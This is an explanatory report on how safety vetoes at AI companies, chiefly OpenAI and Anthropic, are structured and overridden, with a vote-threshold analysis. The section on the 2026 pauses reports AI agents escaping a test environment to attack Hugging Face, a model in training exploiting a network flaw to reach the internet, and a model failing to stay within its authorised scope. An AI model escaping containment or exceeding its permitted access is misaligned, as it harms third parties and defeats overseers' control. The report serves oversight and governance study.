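# Safety vetoes at AI companies and the rules for overruling them

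## Safety vetoes and overrides: the basic ideas

A safety veto is a formal power to block a decision on safety grounds. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), the decision is typically whether to begin a large training run or release a finished model. The group that holds the veto, or advises on it, is the review body. Many rules that create a veto also let another group, the overriding body, set it aside. An override is that group's decision to let the blocked action go ahead. It often requires a supermajority, which is a set share of the votes above one half, such as two-thirds.

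The vocabulary of vetoes comes from constitutions. Roman tribunes could block the acts of magistrates, and medieval European kings could reject what their parliaments proposed. *Presidential Veto Powers* (Bulmer, 2017), a guide for people who draft constitutions, describes the veto as a reactive power that lets its holder keep things as they are but not start anything new. A review body at an AI company can likewise refuse a model but cannot order a safer one. It can still use its veto to bargain. Presidents win concessions from legislatures by threatening vetoes that they never cast, and developers who expect a refusal may add safeguards before anyone votes.

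A formal power may be hard to enforce. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, thought it close to impossible to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A contract can bind the company to an outside board's decisions, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring them is liability for breach of contract.

### Four strengths of veto

Vetoes differ in how hard they are to override. The weakest check is advice, which is not strictly a veto because the review body gives its view and someone else decides. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, works this way. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, the group recommends safeguards and the leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Ireland's president must likewise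 hear a Council of State before sending a bill to the Supreme Court, but need not follow its advice. Bulmer explains that if the advice were binding, the advisers would hold the real power. Ignoring advice can still have consequences for a company. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, a maker of police equipment, resigned publicly after the company announced taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting them first.

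A suspensive veto delays a decision. Some last for a fixed time. In Ecuador, nobody can override the president's veto for a year, after which the legislature can pass the bill anyway by a two-thirds vote. Others last only until another vote. ConstitutionNet's *Suspensive Veto* describes the kind that sends a bill back to parliament, where the same majority that passed it can pass it again. Bulmer notes that even this pause can defeat a bill whose supporters are wavering, since it lets them change their minds without losing face. For AI, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) includes a suspensive veto in its proposal for a single joint effort to build AI of roughly human generality. Any member of staff who fears an imminent and extreme risk can trigger a first halt, and longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people.

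A veto that can be overridden stands unless the overriding body reaches a set majority against it. Its strength depends on whether that majority can be reached, and if it never can, the veto is absolute in practice. According to figures that Bulmer cites, US presidents cast 173 vetoes between Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the end of Barack Obama's first term, and Congress overrode 16 of them, or 9.2 per cent.

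An absolute veto cannot be overridden. Chile's 1833 constitution gave the president an absolute veto, but few democracies do so now. It survives mainly where presidents can veto a bill only for being unconstitutional, since no majority can make such a bill constitutional. A safety reviewer could similarly argue that a vote does not make a dangerous model harmless. The parallel is only partial, because reviewers and directors will often disagree about whether the model is dangerous.

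One office can hold vetoes of different strengths. The president of Cyprus has an absolute veto over laws on foreign affairs, defence and security, and a symbolic one over other laws. Similarly, a lab could allow an absolute veto over publishing a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone with a copy run the model, because it cannot take them back once they are out. A suspensive veto might be enough for a service that the company can switch off.

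### The bodies, and an example lab

Several people and groups at an AI company can hold the power to advise, block or override. A safety advisory group, made up of employees, assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive usually decides whether to release the model. The board of directors can replace the chief executive and, at OpenAI, can also reverse a release decision. A board committee is a small group of directors who oversee one subject. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* An outside trust can act as a mission guardian, which has the power to put a company's social mission above its investors' wishes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints and removes four of the company's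 seven directors. Shareholders also choose directors. At Anthropic they choose the other three, and the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

Few companies have a strong check on the chief executive's power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' safety policies, found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee and that in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over the final decision. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that companies also appoint a board of independent experts to oversee their internal use of advanced models.

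In a hypothetical lab, a seven-member safety review board can block a release with four votes, and a nine-member board of directors can override the block. The number of directors' votes an override should require depends partly on the voting base, which is the total used to calculate the required share. This total can be all seats, filled seats, members present or votes cast. If an override requires a supermajority, the blocking minority is the smallest group of directors who can prevent it by refusing their support.

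The lab has finished a new model. Its staff test whether the model could give an untrained person serious help in making a biological weapon, and it scores just above the lab's limit. The product team objects that the graders gave credit for answers any student could find in a textbook. The testers reply that they had only two weeks, and that with more time they would have gotten more dangerous answers. Four members of the review board vote to block the release and three vote against. The chief executive asks the directors to override the decision.

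Real companies face similar disputes. In November 2026, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed an Axios report that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether their companies could safely release some models still under development.

### Why have a veto, and why let anyone override it

The case for the veto starts from incentives. At the example lab, the chief executive, the product team and the investors all gain if the model ships, while much of any harm would fall on other people. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argued that profit and the public good conflict inside AI companies, and that the people who look after the public good need protection from the ordinary chain of command. His example was OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as of October 2024.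 The chief executive chose its members and chair after consulting the board, and the framework did not protect them from removal. The directors relied on the group and the team beneath it for their knowledge of the risks, so the chief executive controlled the make-up of the groups whose reports the directors would need in order to challenge him.

The case for a safety veto doesn't require reviewers to be wiser than executives. Hamilton defended the American president's veto on similar grounds in *The Federalist 73* (1788). Critics doubted that one man would have more virtue or wisdom than a whole legislature. Hamilton replied that the veto didn't depend on this, because a legislature can err through haste, faction or a passing mood, and several differently placed bodies are unlikely to make the same error at the same time. The argument is only as strong as the differences between the bodies,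 so reviewers who own the same shares as the directors and read the same management reports add little.

The review board can also fail, either by making the wrong decision, perhaps because the graders were too generous, or by deadlocking. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too high a majority or quorum (the minimum number of members who must take part) biases a board towards inaction. The effect of inaction depends on how the lab has written its rule. The example lab needs four votes to block a release, so if the board splits three to three with one member absent, the lab releases the model. If the lab instead needed four votes to approve a release, the same split would block it.

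The body can also be captured, meaning that people with an interest in the outcome come to control it. An override helps only if the captured body blocks too much, for example because its members object to the company's whole business. If the chief executive fills the review board with friends who don't veto anything, the directors have nothing to override.

The hardest objection to answer is that the reviewers may be accountable to nobody. Bulmer asks why one president's decision should outweigh that of an entire assembly, and the same question applies to four reviewers. Shareholders or a trust can replace directors, but if nobody can replace the reviewers, they are protected from correction as well as pressure. Schuett and colleagues accepted that a powerful ethics board would itself need oversight. They suggested a central organisation overseeing the boards of several companies as one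 possibility, but left the question open.

Hamilton also thought that an override could make a veto more useful. The British king could refuse any bill outright, and for that reason he hardly dared to; no monarch had done so since 1708. A president who returns a bill with objections risks less, because the objections prevail only if more than a third of the legislators agree, in which case the president is not acting alone. Hamilton was predicting how a constitution not yet in force would work, and his argument applies only when whoever holds the veto has potential allies on the overriding body. Reviewers at the example lab who expect a few directors to support them may block a model that they would otherwise have approved. The possibility of an override would not encourage them in this way if all nine directors plainly wanted the release.

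### Two errors

A lab can err by allowing a dangerous release or by blocking a safe one. A veto is meant to stop dangerous releases, and an override is meant to allow safe ones that were vetoed. Given the same evidence, a rule that makes one error less common tends to make the other more common.

A simple calculation shows how people can disagree about whether to block a release. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous, *D* the harm from releasing it if it is, and *B* the benefit lost by blocking it if it is safe. The expected loss is *pD* from releasing the model and (1 − *p*)*B* from blocking it, so blocking is better when *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *D*). If the harm would be 99 times the lost benefit, the threshold is 1 per cent. A product manager who puts *p* at half a per cent and a tester who puts it at 5 per cent will then want opposite decisions, even though they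 agree on everything else. Two other colleagues might accept the same test result but disagree about *D*.

Hamilton conceded that a power to stop bad laws also stops good ones. He accepted this because he thought legislatures changed the law too often, so preventing bad laws mattered more than losing a few good ones. Safety reviewers can use part of this reasoning, because a blocked model can be released a month later, after a better test, whereas some releases are permanent. But Hamilton's veto kept the existing law in place, while a lab's veto may not preserve the status quo, since a rival can release a similar model in the meantime. Caputo concedes that delay has another drawback, because friction and money spent on safety reduce what a company can spend on delivering the benefits of AI.

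### Override, appeal, waiver and rule change

If the nine directors vote to release the model despite the block, that is an override. The review board acted within its powers, the lab's limit doesn't change, and the directors don't have to find that anyone made a mistake. They need enough votes and must meet any other requirements in the rules, such as providing a statement of reasons, which is a written record of why they overrode the block, who decided and on what evidence.

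An appeal is a request to check whether the review board was right. The chief executive might take the dispute to an outside panel of testing experts, and if the panel finds the grading faulty, the block is lifted because it was mistaken. Colombia separates appeals from overrides. Its legislature can override a veto made on policy grounds, but if the president objects that a bill is unconstitutional and the legislature passes it again, the bill goes to the Constitutional Court, whose ruling binds the president. A lab could similarly have experts decide what the test showed and directors decide how much risk the company should accept.

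A waiver excuses a single case from a requirement. The chief executive might sign a waiver letting one model ship without passing the weapons test, perhaps only to a hundred vetted customers, while every later model still has to pass. If the waiver comes early enough, the review board never votes, so there is no veto to override.

Changing the rule alters the requirement for later cases as well as the current one. For example, the directors could raise the limit above the model's score. OpenAI made a change of this general kind in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. Under the earlier policy, it would not release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the new policy allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts were divided over the revision, though some praised the company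 for publishing it voluntarily.

These distinctions matter because directors who want a release can take whichever route is easiest. If an override at the example lab needed seven of the nine votes and an amendment to the limit needed only five, five directors could release the model by amending the limit. A waiver or an amendment used this way is a bypass, a way to avoid the veto without a formal override.

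## Who can stop an AI release today, and who can overrule them

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic ordinarily decide whether to release a model, but people outside management at each company can also refuse. At OpenAI, a committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can halt any release on safety grounds. At Anthropic, a release needs approval from the board and an outside trust only when the case for going ahead takes a particular form. Neither company is known to publish a rule that lets a supermajority overrule a refusal by these bodies.

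### A release decision at OpenAI

Suppose the example lab's model, which scored just above the limit on the biological weapons test, belonged to OpenAI. The company would handle it under its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development.

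Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that seldom refuses requests, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a score above the limit is not decisive, and the product team could argue at this stage that the graders were too generous. The group can also ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or an outside evaluation, which would help the testers who had only two weeks.

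If the group concludes that the model has reached High, it then reviews the Safeguards Report, which describes how someone could use the model to cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. It is supposed to reduce the risk with as little disruption to the company as possible.

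The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, and OpenAI explicitly denies the group any power to "filibuster". A majority within the group has no formal weight, because the chair makes any final decision on the group's behalf. Leadership appoints both the chair and the members, who serve one-year terms. Four of seven reviewers, enough to block the model at the example lab, could only try to persuade the chair at OpenAI, and the chief executive could still reject the chair's recommendation.

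OpenAI's board ranks above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision or order a different course. OpenAI does not say how many votes this takes. It also does not limit the power to stopping releases, so on the wording alone the board could also overrule a chief executive's refusal to release a model.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal duties in California and the European Union. According to the new document, it and the Preparedness Framework together describe the company's practices, but the two do not have the same legal force. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who regard OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a loss for the public, points out that breaking the newer document can bring penalties under California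 law. The campaign also objects that this document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. If the campaign is right, the group's role depends on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can depart from at less legal risk.

### The committee that can halt a release

The Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring and understates what the Safety and Security Committee can now do. The committee began in 2024 as an advisory group to the board. After the group reviewed the company's practices for 90 days, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that it would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests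 for major releases. Together with the full board, it could delay a release until its safety concerns were addressed.

Its present powers come from agreements with two states. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its investors' interests with a wider public good. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in the state. Each agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

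Both lists include the power to halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) goes further and provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

If the committee has an approval right, a tied vote would block a release, but if it only has a power to halt, a tie would let the release go ahead, as with the example lab's two possible voting rules. The contract would show which applies, but Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has disclosed nothing about it. OpenAI also has not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right extends.

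The arrangement is still harder to ignore than an ordinary internal policy. OpenAI's committee belongs to a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company and can remove the company's directors. California's attorney general must receive the contract and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. OpenAI and the attorney general must take disputes over their memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end it alone.

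No published document describes a way to override the committee. The nonprofit's board is the body most likely to have that power, because it gave the committee its authority through a written consent adopted in September 2024. California asked for notice of changes to that authority but did not reserve a right to forbid them. If the board disliked the committee's refusal to allow a release, it could therefore presumably notify the state and then narrow the committee's powers by whatever vote the board's rules require.

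The directors could not properly overrule a safety veto to protect revenue. Under the company's charter, they may consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security questions, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the same mission. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so directors could still disagree about whether a model's risks justify holding it back. A director could sincerely argue that holding back a useful model would delay those benefits or let a less careful rival take the lead.

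### Who sits on the committee

The committee's independence depends on how many of its members also run the company. Kolter is not on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In November 2025, the committee's other three members were on the board (Fortune, 2025). One was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US military's Cyber Command.

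The states had tried to reduce this overlap. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year. Ten months later, Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who wasn't on the company's board. The company had added two directors in the meantime, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but put them on both boards. Not For Private Gain also noted that both men run companies that are large enough OpenAI customers to be profiled on its website.

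In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to its board and the committee. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment brought the number of directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board to two, as Delaware had asked. If the three company directors whom Fortune counted on the committee are still serving, it now has five members, and those three could outvote Kolter and Christiano if a simple majority decides. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it does.

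Christiano is unlikely to approve releases out of politeness. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He added that his joining neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour they could verify.

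The members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. They therefore depend on evidence from people who work for the chief executive, which is the problem Caputo described. But under the California agreement, the company must lend the nonprofit staff and resources without charge, and if the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, its board decides. How much help the committee has asked for is not public. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation, even though the nonprofit's committee can halt the company's releases.

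Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has used its power. In May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he said that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that it had delayed models many other times by asking for more data before its final review. His mention of a final review suggests that models wait for the committee, which would fit an approval right.

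Kolter also said that nobody had pushed back. The two delays therefore show that the committee can slow a release when management accepts the decision, but not what would happen if the chief executive had promised the model to customers and insisted on the date. Outsiders don't know when or why the delays happened, so they can't tell whether the committee held back something dangerous or waited a few days for a late test result.

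### A release decision at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the approvals needed depend on the argument for release. The company described its process in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a commentary by a specialist in AI standards, compares the filing with the company's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examines whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case and may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

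Under the policy, the company assesses the dangers and its plans for dealing with them in a Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plans can go ahead. Sharma does not explain what happens if the two disagree. The officer can veto the chief executive's decision if both must agree, but is only an adviser if the chief executive's view prevails.

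If the example lab's model belonged to Anthropic and its safeguards had held up well in testing, the two executives could approve it themselves. Suppose instead that the safeguards were weaker, but a rival was already selling a model that gave the same help with biological weapons. The executives might argue that one more such model would make little difference. If the case for release relied heavily on that argument, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the Risk Report explicitly.

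There is good reason to treat this argument differently. In the calculation from the previous section, releasing a dangerous model causes harm *D*. If a rival's model already makes most of that harm possible, a second model adds less harm, and the case for blocking it is weaker. But the rival can reason the same way about Anthropic's model, so each company can conclude that its own release adds little while the total risk grows. Executives who are watching a competitor gain customers are also poorly placed to judge how much difference their own model would make.

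OpenAI permits a related argument under different conditions. It can adjust its safeguards if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework requires no special approval for this from the board or the nonprofit, whereas Anthropic also controls who must accept the argument. A company worried about a race between developers could combine OpenAI's conditions with Anthropic's approval requirement.

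In the cases that need their approval, Anthropic's board and trust each have a nearly absolute veto. If either refuses, the condition for going ahead isn't met, and Sharma describes no vote that could override the refusal. He asks how management, the board and the trust would resolve a disagreement, and who ensures that the company gets the approvals before it proceeds. The word "heavily" makes the second question harder. Competing models exist at nearly every release, so many Risk Reports could mention them. If the two executives also decide how heavily a report relies on that argument, they can influence whether anyone else gets a vote.

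The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to a Reuters report on the filing, carried by KSL, its two members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. The committee helps oversee model safety and security, but neither Sharma nor KSL describes a power to block a release.

The companies also differ in who could enforce the rules from outside. California's attorney general has an agreement with OpenAI that a court can interpret. Anthropic's outside shareholders can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year. Most investors would have to rely on the trustees, the company or the holder of the founders' special share to act.

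### The rules side by side

The table sets out what is public about the two companies. The entries for Anthropic follow the accounts of Sharma and KSL.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses or recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Frontier Red Team, for cyber capabilities |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who else must approve | Safety and Security Committee, under an undisclosed contract | Board and trust, if the case relies heavily on the risk from other AI systems |
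| Who can halt or reverse a release decision | Safety and Security Committee can halt; board can reverse | No general power described |
| Vote needed to block | Undisclosed | No number given |
| Supermajority override of a refusal | None published | None described |
| Published reasons | Promised for major releases, with redactions; none public for the committee's two formal delays | No duty described |

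Other developers' policies share some of these features. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers conditions for halting development and mechanisms for internal and external oversight. METR stresses that each policy is different. A promise to halt if a model proves too dangerous doesn't specify who makes that judgment, and the 2025 review of twelve companies' policies found that it was usually the chief executive. No large developer is known to have published a rule that lets a supermajority override a safety decision, so the example lab's nine directors have no real precedent to copy.

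In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A board committee does not necessarily have the power to stop a release. OpenAI's does, but public accounts of Anthropic's describe only oversight.

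### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models several times in 2026, which lets readers compare the formal rules with what happened. The trouble began with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part.

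OpenAI staff had chances to stop the tests earlier. Not For Private Gain, drawing on the company's technical report, says that staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the cybersecurity tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee about these warnings.

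None of these decisions concerned a release. The committee's authority covers development as well as deployment, so it could in principle have intervened, but only if its members had known about a problem in a test that was already running. A committee that first sees a model at its final review cannot prevent harm the model does during testing. The Preparedness Framework covers some agents that the company uses only internally, and it requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical. It gives much less detail on who must stop a test that is going wrong.

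The first pause followed in August. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited these findings and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment during training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks on models meant for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Many projects related to Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until they met a tougher security standard.

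*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. Executives explained the measures to the press. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. The public record does not appear to contain an order from the Safety and Security Committee. Executives who impose a pause can usually also end it, and OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August.

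That restart tested one of the framework's firmest commitments, that if a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. The 2025 framework contains no such standards. OpenAI wrote at the time that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. By early September it had designated Astra as Critical and begun to release it without publishing an update.

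Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI was improvising protections as it needed them, although the framework envisaged standards set in advance. OpenAI could reply that it did specify protections, including isolated testing, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. The commitment does not say where or how the standards must be written down. But if the same people can write the standard and decide whether they have met it, they can end the halt whenever they want. A stronger rule would have required the committee to approve the standard before work resumed, and the committee may have done so privately.

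On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was revising the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. No revised Preparedness Framework appears to have followed by 18 November, when the company published a longer account of its safeguards. The proposal would move the decision earlier, from release to training, where the summer's problems arose. How much it would constrain developers depends on who could reject an inadequate safety case.

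The second major pause began after a model in training exploited a faulty network setting on 20 September and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the November account. The company also built a "control room" that can cut off a research job's further output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. No committee vote could work that quickly, which matters because the Hugging Face attack unfolded over a weekend. The report does not say who may give the instruction, or whether someone senior can cancel it.

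In late September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case is the closest to the decision at the example lab, since both involve a finished model, a planned release and worrying test results. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account, places such decisions in a process where staff may review their safety determinations with the Safety Advisory Group, under the oversight of the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" makes this weaker than the 2025 framework, under which every covered release goes to the group for a recommendation.

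OpenAI has not published a record of who made the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The committee could have refused to approve the release, or influenced the decision without a vote by making clear that it would refuse. Executives could also have stopped the release themselves after reading the test results, with the committee hearing about it afterwards. Outsiders would see the same result in each case, but only a refusal against management's wishes would show that the committee can stop a release that the chief executive wants.

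## How many votes an override should need

The example lab could require two-thirds of its directors to agree before they override the review board. On a nine-seat board, the number of votes needed depends on whether the threshold is based on all seats, filled seats or directors present. Two-thirds of all nine seats is six votes. If two seats are vacant, two-thirds of the filled seats rounds up to five. If five directors attend, two-thirds of those present rounds up to four. A threshold of 67 per cent of all nine seats would require seven votes, because 67 per cent of nine is 6.03.

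### What to count

Counting only the members present lets the directors act when some of them are ill or unreachable. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, counts its majorities this way, according to Schuett and colleagues. But whoever calls the meeting can influence who attends. If four of the lab's directors favour the release and five oppose it, the override fails when everyone attends but passes by four votes to one when four of the opponents are absent. A quorum of seven would help, because an override would then need at least five votes. A notice period would also help. The Oversight Board must give its members eight weeks' notice of a meeting in person and, except in an emergency, two days' notice of a remote one.

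Counting filled seats removes the problem of absence but makes resignations risky. Suppose a nine-member board splits five to four in favor of an override, one vote short of two-thirds. If two opponents resign in protest, the five supporters make up more than two-thirds of the remaining seven directors and can override the veto. Counting all nine seats prevents this, but a long vacancy then has the same effect as a vote against every override, and whoever appoints the directors could make overrides harder by leaving seats empty. For a rare and serious decision, counting all seats still seems the safest choice, provided that the lab also sets a deadline for filling vacancies.

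Directors may also attend and abstain. Schuett and colleagues mention members who feel poorly informed, are uncertain, or mildly disapprove but don't want to actively oppose the decision. If the rule counts only votes cast, two votes to one is a two-thirds majority even when the other six directors abstain. If the rule counts all seats or all members present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. That suits an override, because a director who can't tell whether the model is safe hasn't given the lab a reason to release it.

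A recusal is harder to treat fairly, because a director with a conflict of interest has to stay out of the vote regardless of their views. One director might run a company that is waiting to buy the new model, for example. If the rule counts all seats, that director's recusal works as a vote against the release. The lab could instead count only the directors who aren't recused. With one recusal, two-thirds of the remaining eight still rounds up to six votes, but a second recusal lowers the requirement to five. The chief executive would then have a reason to claim that two opponents had conflicts. An outside lawyer should settle such claims, using criteria the lab wrote before anyone cast a veto.

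Ties cause little trouble under a supermajority rule. If eight directors split four to four, they fall short of the six votes needed and the veto stands. Under a simple majority of votes cast, a chair with a casting vote could turn the same split into an override. Proxy votes are a bigger risk, since a busy director might hand a vote to the chief executive who asked for the override. Meta's Oversight Board doesn't allow proxy votes.

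### The chance of error at each number of votes

An override is wrong if the blocked model is dangerous and right if it is safe. Suppose each director votes for a wrong override with probability 0.3 and for a right one with probability 0.8, and that the directors make up their minds independently. These are made-up values, since nobody has measured how well the directors of AI companies judge such cases. If each of *n* directors votes yes with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least *k* yes votes is:

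P(at least *k* votes) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* directors out of *n*, so C(9, 6) is 84. When the override is wrong, the chance that a particular six directors vote yes and the other three vote no is 0.3⁶ × 0.7³, or about 0.00025. Multiplying by 84 gives a 2.1 per cent chance of exactly six yes votes. Adding the chances of seven, eight and nine gives a 2.5 per cent chance of at least six.

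| Votes needed, out of nine | Wrong overrides that pass | Right overrides that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.9% | 98.0% |
| 6 | 2.5% | 91.4% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 43.6% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 13.4% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six prevents about three-quarters of the wrong overrides, but also about 7 per cent of the right ones. Raising it from seven to eight prevents only a handful of wrong overrides, because few are left, and a large share of the right ones.

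The table assumes a single vote. If the chief executive could ask again after each defeat, and the directors decided independently each time, a wrong override would pass within four attempts 9.7 per cent of the time under the six-vote rule, about as often as in one attempt under the five-vote rule. The true figure would be lower because directors' earlier views would usually carry over into later votes, but allowing unlimited attempts still makes a wrong override more likely than the table shows.

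By the same formula, requiring four votes out of five passes wrong overrides 3.1 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than requiring six out of nine. It passes right overrides 73.7 per cent of the time. If absences were random, a small meeting would therefore mainly make right overrides harder to pass. The reason to avoid counting only those present is that somebody may have chosen who is absent.

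### Setting the number from the cost of each error

Which row of the table is best depends on how much worse one error is than the other, which the table doesn't show. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, worked out the best rule for combining several advisers' yes-or-no votes. The rule depends on how accurate the advisers are, how likely each answer was before they voted, and how bad each mistake would be. Nitzan and Paroush assumed that an adviser is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, but the lab's directors recognise 80 per cent of right overrides and only 70 per cent of wrong ones. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations*, extended the result to cases like this.

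Raising the requirement from five votes to six changes the outcome only when exactly five directors vote yes. That happens 6.6 per cent of the time when the override is right and 7.4 per cent of the time when it is wrong. So if right and wrong overrides are equally common, one that gets exactly five votes is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Exactly six votes are 8.4 times as likely when the override is right as when it is wrong. Each additional director who switches from no to yes multiplies this ratio by nine and a third, so it reaches 78 at seven votes, 731 at eight and about 6,800 at nine.

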